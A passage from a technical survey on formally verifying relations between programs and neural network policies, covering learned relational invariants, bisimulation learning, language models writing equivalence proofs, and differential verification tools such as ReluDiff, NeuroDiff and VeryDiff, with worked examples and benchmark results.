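Wang and Wang tested Code2RelInv on 31 problems covering equivalence, non-interference and continuity (whether tiny changes in the input can cause jumps in the output), and it found an inductive and sufficient invariant for every one. In the multiplication example, the plain search tried 1,389 candidates, the search with reinforcement learning tried 147, and the search that also pruned failures tried 5. The plain search timed out on three problems. On the hardest of those, the full system ran for 19 minutes and tried 7,241 candidates.

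The earlier tool Code2Inv solved four of the problems within a four-hour limit and took 124 to 201 times as long on those. The comparison is a little unfair because Code2Inv was designed for single programs. It combines variables in a condition when the value of one depends on the other, which never happens with variables from two separate programs. In the multiplication example, it never generated a condition linking k with k′.

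### What a bisimulation is

An invariant for a product relates the two programs at matching points in their loops. A bisimulation relates states by what can happen from then on, so it also suits systems that never stop. It assumes that each state has labels for the facts an observer can see, such as "underway", "goal" or "crash". A relation between states is a bisimulation if every two related states

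- have the same labels, and
- can match each other's moves, meaning that if either can move to some state, the other can move to a state related to it.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their start states.

This strict version compares the systems step by step, while a stutter-insensitive bisimulation ignores how many steps a system takes before anything visible changes. In the example environment, policy A goes from S directly to the goal or the crash, while policy D goes through M first. If S and M both have the label "underway", the strict version distinguishes the policies because D can take a step and still be underway, and A can't. The stutter-insensitive version treats them as equivalent because both start underway and can then reach either final state.

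Like refinement, both versions leave out probabilities, so we can't use them to show that A is riskier than D. A bisimulation for Markov chains must also match the probabilities of moving into each group of related states.

### Learning a bisimulation from counterexamples

Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, compute stutter-insensitive bisimulations for deterministic programs whose variables are integers. The states may be infinite in number, so the method generalises from samples. A learner proposes three things that fit the sampled states:

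- a decision tree that sorts all states into finitely many classes;
- a successor for each class, which is the class that its states move to next, or the class itself if they never leave;
- a ranking function for each class, which gives every state a whole number from 0 upwards.

If a class has another class as its successor, each step must either enter that successor or stay in the class and lower the rank. The rank can't fall forever, so every state in the class eventually leads to the successor. A solver searches all possible states for one that breaks these rules. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and tries again.

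One of their examples is a program that takes two integers x and y and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The visible labels are "running" and "stopped". With sample states chosen here for illustration, a first round could go like this:

1. The sample contains (6, 2), which moves to (4, 2), and (4, 2), which moves to (2, 2), where the program stops.
2. The learner puts all running states in one class, makes "stopped" its successor and proposes x + y as the rank. Both samples fit. The first step lowers the rank from 8 to 6, and the second enters the successor.
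3. The solver searches all pairs of integers and returns (3, 0). Subtracting 0 changes nothing, so the program keeps running and the rank stays at 3.
4. The learner adds (3, 0) to the sample. A single running class can no longer work. If its successor is "stopped", then (3, 0) breaks the rules under every ranking function. If the class is its own successor, (4, 2) breaks them by leaving.

The learner therefore has to split the running states. After more rounds, it separates those in which both numbers are positive from the rest. In the first class, each step lowers x + y until the program stops, while in the second the program never stops. The solver finds no counterexample to this version, which proves it for every pair of integers. Abate and colleagues report that the whole process took 0.6 seconds on average.

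As in Coeus, the learned part is only a proposal, so a bad guess leads to another round. Unlike a failed proof attempt in Coeus, a counterexample here is a concrete state that a person can check by hand.

Abate and colleagues use the method to shrink a large system to a small one that is easier to analyse. It could also be used to compare two systems by placing them side by side as a single system with two start states. If the learner put both start states in the same class, the systems would be equivalent in the stutter-insensitive sense. Putting them in different classes would not settle whether the systems are equivalent, because the learner may split states more finely than necessary.

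The approach is useful when the system has very many states but few classes are enough. For a clock synchronisation protocol with 250 million states, bisimulation learning took 1.6 seconds on average, and the same result was used to check both properties. The fastest method in nuXmv, an established verification tool, took 193 seconds for the first property and exceeded the 500-second limit on the second. On a version with 250 states, nuXmv was at least as fast as bisimulation learning.

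Some systems have no finite bisimulation. Abate and colleagues describe a counter that goes down by 1 until it reaches 0, with the labels "zero", "even" and "odd". Each starting number produces a different sequence of labels, so each needs its own class, and the learner would keep splitting classes forever.

The first version also requires each state to have exactly one next state. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems in which a state can have several next states, up to a fixed number. A single state is then not enough as a counterexample, so the solver returns a pair of states from the same class, one of which has a move that the other can't match. In one of the paper's examples, a program with two integers makes an arbitrary choice in its loop, and the learner splits the running states at the line 2x − y = 0. One side of the line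 contains exactly the states from which the program can either stop or run forever, depending on the choices.

Abate and colleagues found only one other tool that can handle infinite systems of this kind for properties that mix statements about some runs with statements about all runs. Their method was faster on that tool's benchmarks.

### Language models as provers

Language models can also write candidate invariants. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a model propose loop invariants and a verifier test directly whether each one helps to prove the target statement. The method was evaluated with nine models on 866 problems and outperformed earlier verifiers that use language models. Wei and colleagues tested it only on single programs, but the same procedure could search for the invariants of a product.

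*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tests five language models on writing complete relational proofs. Its benchmark has 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small languages. One language uses unfamiliar symbols, and the other also inverts the conditions of loops and branches, so that models can't rely on patterns from common languages.

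The models write their proofs as text, in a form of relational Hoare logic that also covers runs that never finish. Each step relates a piece of one program to a piece of the other, and the two pieces must either both finish or both run forever. A checker tests whether each step is valid and whether the steps fit together, using a solver for the logical implications. A model may leave a step as an explicit assumption, but the proof counts only if the solver can confirm it.

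One pair of programs shows why informal arguments are not enough. Both programs compute a row of a Mandelbrot image, one pixel at a time. The original resets x and y to 0 at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version does so at the start of the next. Anthropic's Opus-5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but its explanation wrongly stated that x and y agree whenever both programs are at the top of the outer loop. In one run, the second time they reach that point, x is 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version.

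The correct invariant has separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last. In the formal version of the task, Opus-5.5 at first assumed the relation between the outer loops without proving it, and this assumption covered 80% of the statements in the two programs. It then proved the relation in two rounds of revision, using an invariant with these three cases.

When the models received no feedback, the checker accepted 56.4% of their proofs, from 36% for the weakest model to 94% for the strongest. When the models could revise their proofs after seeing which steps had failed, the overall rate rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Among the models with separately reported figures, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna improved the most, from 40.5% to 73.5%.

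When asked for yes-or-no answers, every model judged at least 66% of the pairs correctly, but all the pairs are equivalent, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The ability to trace code didn't predict success at writing proofs either. Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct outputs of both programs for more than 90% of the pairs, yet it produced the fewest accepted proofs. When judging their own steps, the models approved 27 of 411 claims that the solver refuted.

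An accepted proof may also depend more on the solver than on the model. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-6-Luna with GPT-6.1-Sol on the 146 tasks that both had solved. The assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. Luna's proofs are still valid because the solver confirmed the assumptions, but this approach may fail on larger programs, where the solver can't fill such big gaps.

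Coeus's policy picks from a fixed list of rules and relies on a solver to find the invariants, while a language model also writes the intermediate relations itself. A small grammar of formulas may not contain a relation with three cases, like the one for the Mandelbrot programs, or the solver may find it only after a very long search.

### From programs to neural policies

All of these results concern ordinary programs and transition systems, and none is about a pair of neural policies. Coeus uses a neural policy, but only to order its search. The work needed to apply these methods to a pair of neural policies depends on whether the comparison is open-loop or closed-loop.

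Learning to find an alignment would help little in an open-loop comparison, because feedforward networks have no loops to align. The difficulty is reasoning about their arithmetic. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0. The original ACAS Xu networks have 300 such neurons each, so a solver that treats the two outcomes as separate cases has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check for one network and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ for a pair. Many combinations are impossible, and specialised verifiers avoid checking most of the rest, but the general-purpose solvers in this section were not designed to do so.

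A closed-loop comparison does have a loop. In each pass, both policies choose an action and both copies of the environment move. A relational invariant for two vehicles might state that they are never more than 0.1 metres apart. To prove it with a method like Code2RelInv, someone would need

- the environment written as a program;
- a coupling that links the random draws of the two copies;
- a formula language with real numbers, since Code2RelInv's covers whole numbers and arrays;
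- a checker that can bound the outputs of both networks during one pass.

The last item is harder than the comparison by Xiang and Shao, whose merged network feeds the same input to both halves. After the first step, the two vehicles may be in slightly different places, so the checker must cover every pair of inputs that the invariant allows.

Learned bisimulations have other limitations. Abate and colleagues designed their learner for whole numbers and name continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed, as future work. Exact matching is also too strict for most pairs of trained networks, whose outputs differ at least slightly almost everywhere. A useful relation would have to tolerate small differences and, in a random environment, match probabilities.

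Training data could also be a problem. Coeus learned from hundreds of related problems, and its policies did worse on a different kind of program. For neural policies, someone would first have to assemble a similar collection of policy pairs, with provable relations in enough of them for the learner to receive any reward.

Replacing each network with a decision tree that imitates it avoids the network's arithmetic. A decision tree is an ordinary program made of branches, so the methods for programs apply to it directly. Chen and colleagues tried imitating Coeus's own policies this way, though only to interpret them, and needed trees more than seven levels deep for a reasonable match. A proof about two such trees applies to the original networks only if someone also bounds how far each network can differ from its tree.

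## Bounding the difference between two policy networks

To compare two policy networks, a verifier has to bound how far apart their outputs can be. Xiang and Shao's merged network subtracts one policy's output from the other's only in its last layer. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer.

Comparing a network with itself is a good test because the difference is 0 for every input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, merged two copies of one network and tried to prove with existing verifiers that the outputs differ by less than a small epsilon. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly can't prove it no matter how long it runs. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

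### Passing a difference through the weights

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU. Let h₁ and h₂ be the values that the two networks pass into a layer. Before ReLU, the layer computes

a₁ = W₁h₁ + b₁ and a₂ = W₂h₂ + b₂.

Subtracting these, and then subtracting and adding W₁h₂, gives

a₁ − a₂ = (W₁h₁ − W₁h₂) + (W₁h₂ − W₂h₂) + (b₁ − b₂)
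= W₁(h₁ − h₂) + (W₁ − W₂)h₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The new difference is therefore W₁ times the old difference, plus (W₁ − W₂) times the second network's values, plus the difference between the biases. The calculation is exact up to this point.

If both policies see the same state, the difference starts at 0. If they also have the same weights and biases, every term stays at 0 through all the layers, which is why ReluDiff passes the test above easily. If the weights differ slightly, each layer adds only a little. For example, if two matching weights differ by 0.01 and the value they multiply is only known to lie between 0 and 10, that uncertainty adds at most 0.1 to the difference.

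The formula contains h₂, so the tool still has to bound the second network's values. It also needs bounds on the first network's values to handle ReLU. It therefore runs three analyses side by side, one for each network and one for the difference.

### Passing a difference through ReLU

Over a given input region, a neuron is off if its input is never positive, on if its input is never negative, and undecided otherwise. A pair of matching neurons therefore has nine possible combinations of states. In the table, a₁ and a₂ are the inputs of the two neurons, and d = a₁ − a₂.

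| Neuron in network 1 | Neuron in network 2 | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | d |
| on | off | a₁ |
| off | on | −a₂ |
| undecided | off | ReLU(a₁) |
| off | undecided | −ReLU(a₂) |
| on | undecided | min(a₁, d) |
| undecided | on | max(−a₂, d) |
| undecided | undecided | between min(0, d) and max(0, d) |

If one neuron is off, the difference depends only on the other neuron, so the problem is the same as for a single network. The entry min(a₁, d) follows from a₁ − max(0, a₂), which is the smaller of a₁ and a₁ − a₂. The entry max(−a₂, d) follows in the same way.

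Differential verification gains the most in the last row. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never widens the gap between them. If a₁ exceeds a₂ by 0.1, then ReLU(a₁) exceeds ReLU(a₂) by between 0 and 0.1, even if each input could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Analyzing the two neurons separately would allow a difference of up to 1,000.

### A worked example

For x between −1 and 1, f₁(x) = ReLU(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and f₂(x) = ReLU(0.9x) ranges from 0 to 0.9. Subtracting these separately computed ranges bounds f₁(x) − f₂(x) between −0.9 and 1.

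In lock-step, the difference before ReLU is 1 · 0 + (1 − 0.9)x = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both neurons are undecided, so the last row of the table applies and the difference after ReLU is also in [−0.1, 0.1].

This is still too wide, because f₁ is never smaller than f₂. Splitting the input region at 0 removes the excess. For x in [−1, 0], both neurons are off and the difference is 0. For x in [0, 1], both are on and the difference is 0.1x. Together, the two halves give the true range, [0, 0.1].

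If a second layer multiplies f₁ by 2 and f₂ by 1.9, the new difference is 2 times the old difference plus 0.1 times f₂.

| Method | Difference after ReLU | Difference after the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | [−0.9, 1] | [−1.71, 2] |
| Lock-step bounds | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.2, 0.29] |
| Lock-step bounds, region split at 0 | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.29] |

The true range after the second layer is [0, 0.29]. Lock-step bounds prove epsilon-equivalence for epsilon = 0.3 without splitting, but the separate bounds are far too loose to prove it.

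### Splitting the input region

If the computed difference exceeds epsilon, ReluDiff first tries some sample inputs. If the two networks' outputs differ by more than epsilon on one of them, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, ReluDiff splits the region in two and analyses each part separately. Smaller regions have fewer undecided neurons, so the bounds become tighter. The proof is complete once the computed difference is below epsilon in every part.

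When there are several inputs, ReluDiff chooses which one to split by estimating how differently the two networks respond to each input and multiplying this estimate by the width of the input's range. ReluVal, which verifies single networks, picks the input with the most influence on the output, but when two networks are compared, that input may affect both equally.

Paulsen and colleagues give an example in which x₁ ranges from 0 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. ReluVal's rule scores x₁ at 1.65 and x₂ at 0.5, so it would split x₁. But the two networks respond to x₁ almost identically, and their weights differ most for x₂. ReluDiff's rule scores x₁ at 0.15 and x₂ at 1, so it splits x₂.

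### ReluDiff on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have become the standard test for these tools. Each of the 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe the encounter, and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

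These controllers are compressed versions of a lookup table rather than products of deep reinforcement learning. The proofs in this section don't depend on how a network got its weights, but none of the experiments compares two deep reinforcement learning policies.

Paulsen and colleagues shortened the weights of each network from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove that the score of a chosen piece of advice changed by less than 0.05, which is 5% of the score range (−0.5 to 0.5). The 142 problems covered different networks and input regions, with a limit of 30 minutes each. ReluDiff proved 123 of them. ReluVal proved 69 and DeepPoly proved 8, both working on merged networks.

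For one of the input regions, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal ran for more than six hours and left eight unproved. ReluVal checked over 66 million pieces of the region, and ReluDiff about 66,000. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so somewhat tighter bounds save a lot of computation.

ReluDiff did less well on the largest regions. On one of them, it left 17 of 45 networks unproved and was only 1.7 times as fast as ReluVal.

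### Keeping track of where the difference comes from

ReluDiff carries formulas in terms of the inputs, such as 0.1x, but usually replaces them with plain numbers when it reaches an undecided neuron. In the worked example, it would keep the range [−0.1, 0.1] but forget that the difference depends on x. (The algorithm as printed would even give [−0.1, 1], because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter upper bound, which they mention in a footnote.)

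*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps part of the formula. In the worked example, it bounds the difference after ReLU between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. The overall range is still [−0.1, 0.1], but for any given x the band is only half as wide. Keeping the dependence on x can also help in later layers, for example when the 0.05x term cancels with a −0.05x term in another neuron's difference.

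NeuroDiff also represents some of the remaining errors with symbolic variables. If a neuron's output difference is uncertain, the tool can represent it as x₃ and pass x₃ on to the next layer. If one path through the network then adds 3x₃ and another subtracts 2x₃, the result is x₃, whereas adding the ranges would count the uncertainty five times. Using a variable for every uncertain difference would take too much computation, and in NeuroDiff a new variable in a later layer erases the earlier ones. The tool therefore introduces only a limited number, starting with the earliest layers, where errors can grow the most before reaching the output.

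Paulsen and Wang show the combined effect on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. They compare this network with a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis of each network | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds and named differences | [−1.65, 1.18] |

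On the same 49 networks that Paulsen and colleagues had used for ReluDiff, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster and its bounds were up to five times tighter.

### VeryDiff and differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues built a third tool, VeryDiff, based on zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that each range from −1 to 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a noise term. Applying weights and biases to this form adds no approximation error. For each undecided neuron, VeryDiff adds a new noise term for the approximation error and keeps it until the output. Errors can therefore cancel in later layers, as they do with NeuroDiff's named differences, but VeryDiff does not limit the number of noise terms.

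Zonotopes alone don't solve the problem of comparing a network with itself. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. The neuron is undecided, so each copy of the network gets its own noise term with coefficient 0.5. The two errors are equal, but the analysis treats them as independent, so subtracting one copy from the other gives a difference in [−1, 1].

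VeryDiff therefore computes a separate zonotope for the difference, which starts at 0 and passes through the layers by the rules above. If the two networks are identical, it stays at 0. The difference zonotope needs a new noise term in three of the nine ReLU combinations, those where both neurons are undecided or where one is undecided and the other is on. For the worked example, VeryDiff computes 0.05x + 0.05e, the same band as NeuroDiff's.

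Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on ACAS Xu networks and pruned versions of them, which lack some of the original weights and in some cases were trained further. They compared it with two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and with two older tools for checking equivalence.

| Tool | Pairs proved epsilon-equivalent | Counterexamples found | Median time on shared problems (VeryDiff = 1) |
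|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 |

NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property from VeryDiff, so Teuber and colleagues compared the two separately. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved 169 cases and NeuroDiff proved 121, and VeryDiff's median speed was 43 times higher.

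Some of this advantage could come from other parts of the software, but Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff with the difference zonotope switched off. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases with it on. However, the difference zonotope doesn't help prove that both networks choose the same action.

VeryDiff is weaker than α,β-CROWN at finding counterexamples. On the digit networks, VeryDiff found 62 and α,β-CROWN found 110, probably because α,β-CROWN includes methods designed to attack networks. VeryDiff is also not guaranteed to be complete, because it only splits the input ranges. For example, if the largest difference is exactly epsilon, splitting the ranges into smaller pieces may bring the bound closer to epsilon without ever establishing whether the difference stays within epsilon.

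### Policies that compute with whole numbers

The 16-bit networks in the ReluDiff experiments have less precise weights, but the analysis still treats their calculations as exact. A network for integer hardware also rounds each neuron's output to a whole number and caps it at the largest number the available bits can store. Each neuron's graph is then a staircase with a flat section at either end, so the table of ReLU cases no longer applies.

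QEBVerif, a 2023 tool, analyses such networks in two stages. It first bounds the difference between the original and quantized networks layer by layer, using either plain intervals or formulas. If the bound is too loose, the tool refines it with mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) replaces the first stage with zonotopes. The method treats rounding and capping as one step with one noise term. For example, if a neuron's input can't reach the flat sections, its output differs from its input by at most 0.5. A more precise version also records constraints such as "this output is at least 0" and applies them at the end using linear programming.

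Debbas and colleagues compared this with the formula-based version of QEBVerif's first stage on ten ACAS Xu networks. They stored the networks' values with 6, 8 or 10 bits and let the inputs vary around one fixed state. The table gives the average width of the error bounds over all bit sizes, so smaller is better.

| Allowed change in each input | Zonotopes with linear programming | QEBVerif, first stage |
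|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The new zonotope method gives tighter bounds for small regions, while the older method, QEBVerif, gives tighter bounds for larger ones. QEBVerif also does better with 10 bits at a change of 6/256, where its bounds have a width of 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the zonotopes. Zonotopes without linear programming take about 2 milliseconds, nearly 300 times less than QEBVerif's first stage, but give the loosest bounds on average.

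Debbas and colleagues probably get poor results on large regions because they analyse the two networks separately and subtract only at the end. At 19/256, their bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although a network with more bits should be closer to the original. Most of the width must therefore come from approximating each network, not from the quantization. QEBVerif's bounds, by contrast, get tighter with more bits. Debbas and colleagues also tried using the same noise terms for the inputs of both networks, which made almost no difference on average. This fits what happens in VeryDiff, where the separate noise terms of the undecided neurons cause the trouble.

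These bounds may all be too loose to be useful for ACAS Xu. Paulsen and colleagues describe scores that run from −0.5 to 0.5. If the widths are on the same scale, even a width of 1.4 exceeds the entire range of the scores. The full version of QEBVerif would give tighter bounds but takes much longer.

### One policy and two nearby inputs

The same method can compare two runs of a single policy. A sensor error, for example, might give a policy two slightly different readings of the same situation, and its actions should then be similar. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network N globally robust for given values of ε and δ if, for every pair of inputs x and y in a region,

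if no component of x differs from that of y by more than ε, then |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ δ,

where N(x) is one chosen output. Ordinary local robustness fixes x and varies only y, while global robustness covers all pairs in the region.

Both runs use the same weights and biases, so the formula for the weights simplifies to "new difference = W times old difference". But the difference no longer starts at 0. Each component can start anywhere between −ε and ε, so the possible starting differences form a small box.

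The formula also covers two different policies in slightly different states, because its derivation does not require h₁ and h₂ to come from the same input. In a closed loop, the states differ in this way after the first step.

The starting box needs some care with zonotopes. Suppose that x and y lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues show that several obvious descriptions fail:

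- If both inputs are 0.5 + 0.5e, with the same noise term e, they are always equal and the analysis misses every other pair.
- If each input has its own noise term, the inputs can differ by up to 1.
- If y is x plus an extra term of up to 0.1, then y can be as low as −0.1 or as high as 1.1, outside the permitted range.

Their solution is to give the inputs one large noise term in common and a small one each:

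x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05s and y = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05t.

The difference is 0.05s − 0.05t, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and the two formulas describe exactly the pairs that the problem allows.

Splitting the region can also miss pairs of inputs that fall on opposite sides of the cut. If a tool cuts the range of both inputs at 0.5 and checks each half separately, it never checks the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Athavale and colleagues split the noise terms instead. Cutting e at 0 gives one part where the inputs range from 0 to 0.55 and another where they range from 0.45 to 1, and the overlap covers the pairs on either side of 0.5.

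Their tool, TwoSafe, uses this method to check classifications. No useful classifier can give the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs, because some of these pairs lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. Athavale and colleagues therefore require agreement only when the network is confident. They measure confidence as the probability that the network assigns to its answer. The strict version requires agreement when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs, and the looser version only when it is confident about both.

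On an ACAS Xu network, with inputs that differ by at most 0.001, TwoSafe proved the strict version for confidence levels above 0.99 in about three minutes and for levels above 0.7 in nearly two hours. At 0.6, it reached the two-hour limit on the strict version but proved the looser one in just under two hours. The input region allowed wide ranges for the two angles but narrow ones for the distance and the speeds. Even so, this network has 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier work on this kind of property had reached only 15.

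### Splitting on the sign of the difference

General verifiers often split on a neuron instead of an input, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Fukuda and colleagues look for a better way to split. Their tool, SABRE, chooses a pair of matching neurons and splits on whether the difference between them is positive or negative.

Splitting on the sign of a difference helps with undecided pairs. If the difference d before ReLU could have either sign, a tool has to enclose all the possible differences after ReLU in a sloped band, which also includes some that can't occur. If d is positive, the difference after ReLU is between 0 and d, and if d is negative, it is between d and 0. In a tiny example network, splitting on one neuron's state gives an output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting on the sign of a difference gives [−0.067, 0.15].

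SABRE splits on the pair of neurons that it estimates will tighten the output bounds the most. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, an existing tool that computes bounds without splitting, and used the splitting methods only on the problems that RaVeN couldn't settle. The last column shows results for the better of two methods that split on individual neurons.

| Networks | Problems | Settled by RaVeN | Further problems settled by SABRE | Further problems settled by splitting on single neurons |
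|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

The choice of neurons also matters. When SABRE picked pairs at random, it settled 44 of the remaining ACAS Xu problems instead of 67.

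CIFAR is the exception. For the smallest input differences, 1/256, splitting on single neurons settled 16 problems and SABRE settled only 5. For differences of 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and the other methods settled 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues found that the CIFAR network has many more undecided neurons than the other networks. They argue that if the differences are already small, learning the sign of one of them tightens the result very little.

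RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 of the 817 problems, so most remain open. More time would settle some of them, but not necessarily all, because SABRE is incomplete. Even if the sign of every difference d before ReLU were known, SABRE would still only bound the difference after ReLU between 0 and d.

### Policies with little in common

Deciding epsilon-equivalence is coNP-complete. Working with the differences between the two networks doesn't change that, but it makes many problems easier in practice, though only if the networks are similar.

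The two networks' layers have to match. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff assume that both networks have the same structure. VeryDiff needs the same number of layers but can pad narrower layers with zeros. Adding layers that pass values along unchanged, as in Xiang and Shao's merged network, could make up for missing ones. But their weights would have little in common with those of the corresponding layers in the other network, so W₁ − W₂ would be large.

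Even two networks with the same structure and the same behaviour can have very different weights. Let f₁ have the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), in that order, and the output ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x). Let f₂ be the same network with its two hidden neurons in the opposite order. Both give the same output for every x. But a lock-step analysis matches ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), and for x between −1 and 1 each of these pairs can differ by up to 1 in either direction. With simple intervals, the formula for the output layer gives

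[−1, 1] + 2 · [−1, 1] + (1 − 2) · [0, 1] + (2 − 1) · [0, 1] = [−4, 4].

Analysing the networks separately shows that each output lies in [0, 3], so the difference between the outputs lies in [−3, 3]. This bound is tighter than the lock-step result.

Restoring the original order of f₂'s neurons would solve the problem here. But two policies trained from different random starting weights can't be expected to match neuron by neuron in any order, even if they behave similarly. The method is therefore best suited to pairs where one network is a modified copy of the other, such as a quantized or pruned version. Retrained copies fall in between, depending on how far retraining moves the weights. Teuber and colleagues also warn that larger weight differences can reduce VeryDiff's speed advantage.

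The number of inputs is another limit. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff for controllers with few inputs, where splitting the input ranges works well. ACAS Xu has five, while a policy that takes camera images as input has thousands. On the largest digit network in their experiments, which has 784 inputs and 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases in which every pixel could change slightly. It proved all 100 cases in which three pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed.

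## Checking that two policies choose the same action

Many policies score each action in a short list and choose the one with the highest score. (ACAS Xu chooses the lowest, which only reverses the signs in what follows.) Two such policies can choose different actions even when their scores are close, and the same action when their scores are far apart. If one policy scores "left" and "right" at (0.51, 0.49) and the other at (0.49, 0.51), their scores for each action differ by only 0.02, but the first turns left and the second turns right. If the scores are instead (1, 0) and (100, 0), both policies turn left, although their scores for "left" differ by 99.

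### The margin rule

Close scores do guarantee the same choice if the reference policy has a large enough lead. Suppose that the reference f₁ scores action k at least m higher than every other action, and that each score in f₂ is within ε of the matching score in f₁. In the worst case, f₂ scores k lower by ε and some rival j higher by ε. Writing f₁,ₖ for the score that f₁ gives to action k, this means that

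f₂,ₖ − f₂,ⱼ ≥ (f₁,ₖ − ε) − (f₁,ⱼ + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

If m is greater than 2ε, the result is positive, so f₂ also chooses k. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, the lead m is 0.02 and 2ε is 0.04, so the rule does not guarantee that f₂ chooses k.

Policies can also agree without meeting this condition. If f₂ adds 10 to every score, ε must be at least 10, but the choice never changes. A more precise test bounds how much the gap between two scores changes, instead of how much each score changes. The choice stays the same as long as no gap shrinks by m or more.

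### Searching for a disagreement

VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, checks same-action equivalence with linear programs. A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, which standard solvers can do quickly. VeryDiff first computes zonotopes for the scores of both networks and for the difference between them. Then, for each pair of actions k and j, it maximises f₂,ⱼ − f₂,ₖ under two conditions:

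- f₁ gives k the highest score;
- the scores of f₁ equal those of f₂ plus a difference that the difference zonotope allows.

If the maximum is 0 or less, f₂ never scores j above k on an input where f₁ chooses k. Five actions give 20 ordered pairs of k and j, and if all 20 maxima are 0 or less, the two policies choose the same action throughout the region. A positive maximum may come from scores the networks can't produce, so VeryDiff checks whether the disagreement is real and, if it isn't, splits the region.

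Two policies usually don't choose the same action everywhere on a large region, and better verification can't prove a false property. Suppose that both networks give "left" a score of x, but f₁ gives "right" a score of 0.5 and f₂ gives it 0.51. When x is between 0.5 and 0.51, f₁ chooses "left" and f₂ chooses "right". To be equivalent on a region that includes these values, both networks would have to switch actions at exactly the same point. Pruning a network almost always moves such boundaries a little. Earlier work therefore proved same-action equivalence only on small regions, such as slight changes to one image.

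### Why the problem is hard

Teuber and colleagues' proof that the problem is coNP-complete has two parts. They first show that finding a disagreement is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Given a guess of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, both networks become linear, and a few linear programs can determine whether that pattern contains a disagreement.

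The other part shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Teuber and colleagues encode 3-SAT as a question about a single network f: does any input satisfy a given list of strict linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs? They then build two policies with two actions each:

- Policy 1 outputs the scores y + 1 and y − 1, where y is one of the outputs of f. It always chooses action 1.
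- Policy 2 subtracts the right side of each inequality from the left side and takes the largest result, d. It outputs the scores d and −d, so it chooses action 2 exactly when d is negative, which means that every inequality holds.

The policies therefore disagree on an input exactly when that input solves the original problem. The inequalities must be strict because d = 0 produces a tie, which doesn't count as a disagreement here. Since policy 1 always chooses the same action, the proof also shows that comparing a network with a constant policy is already hard.

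### Why difference bounds don't help

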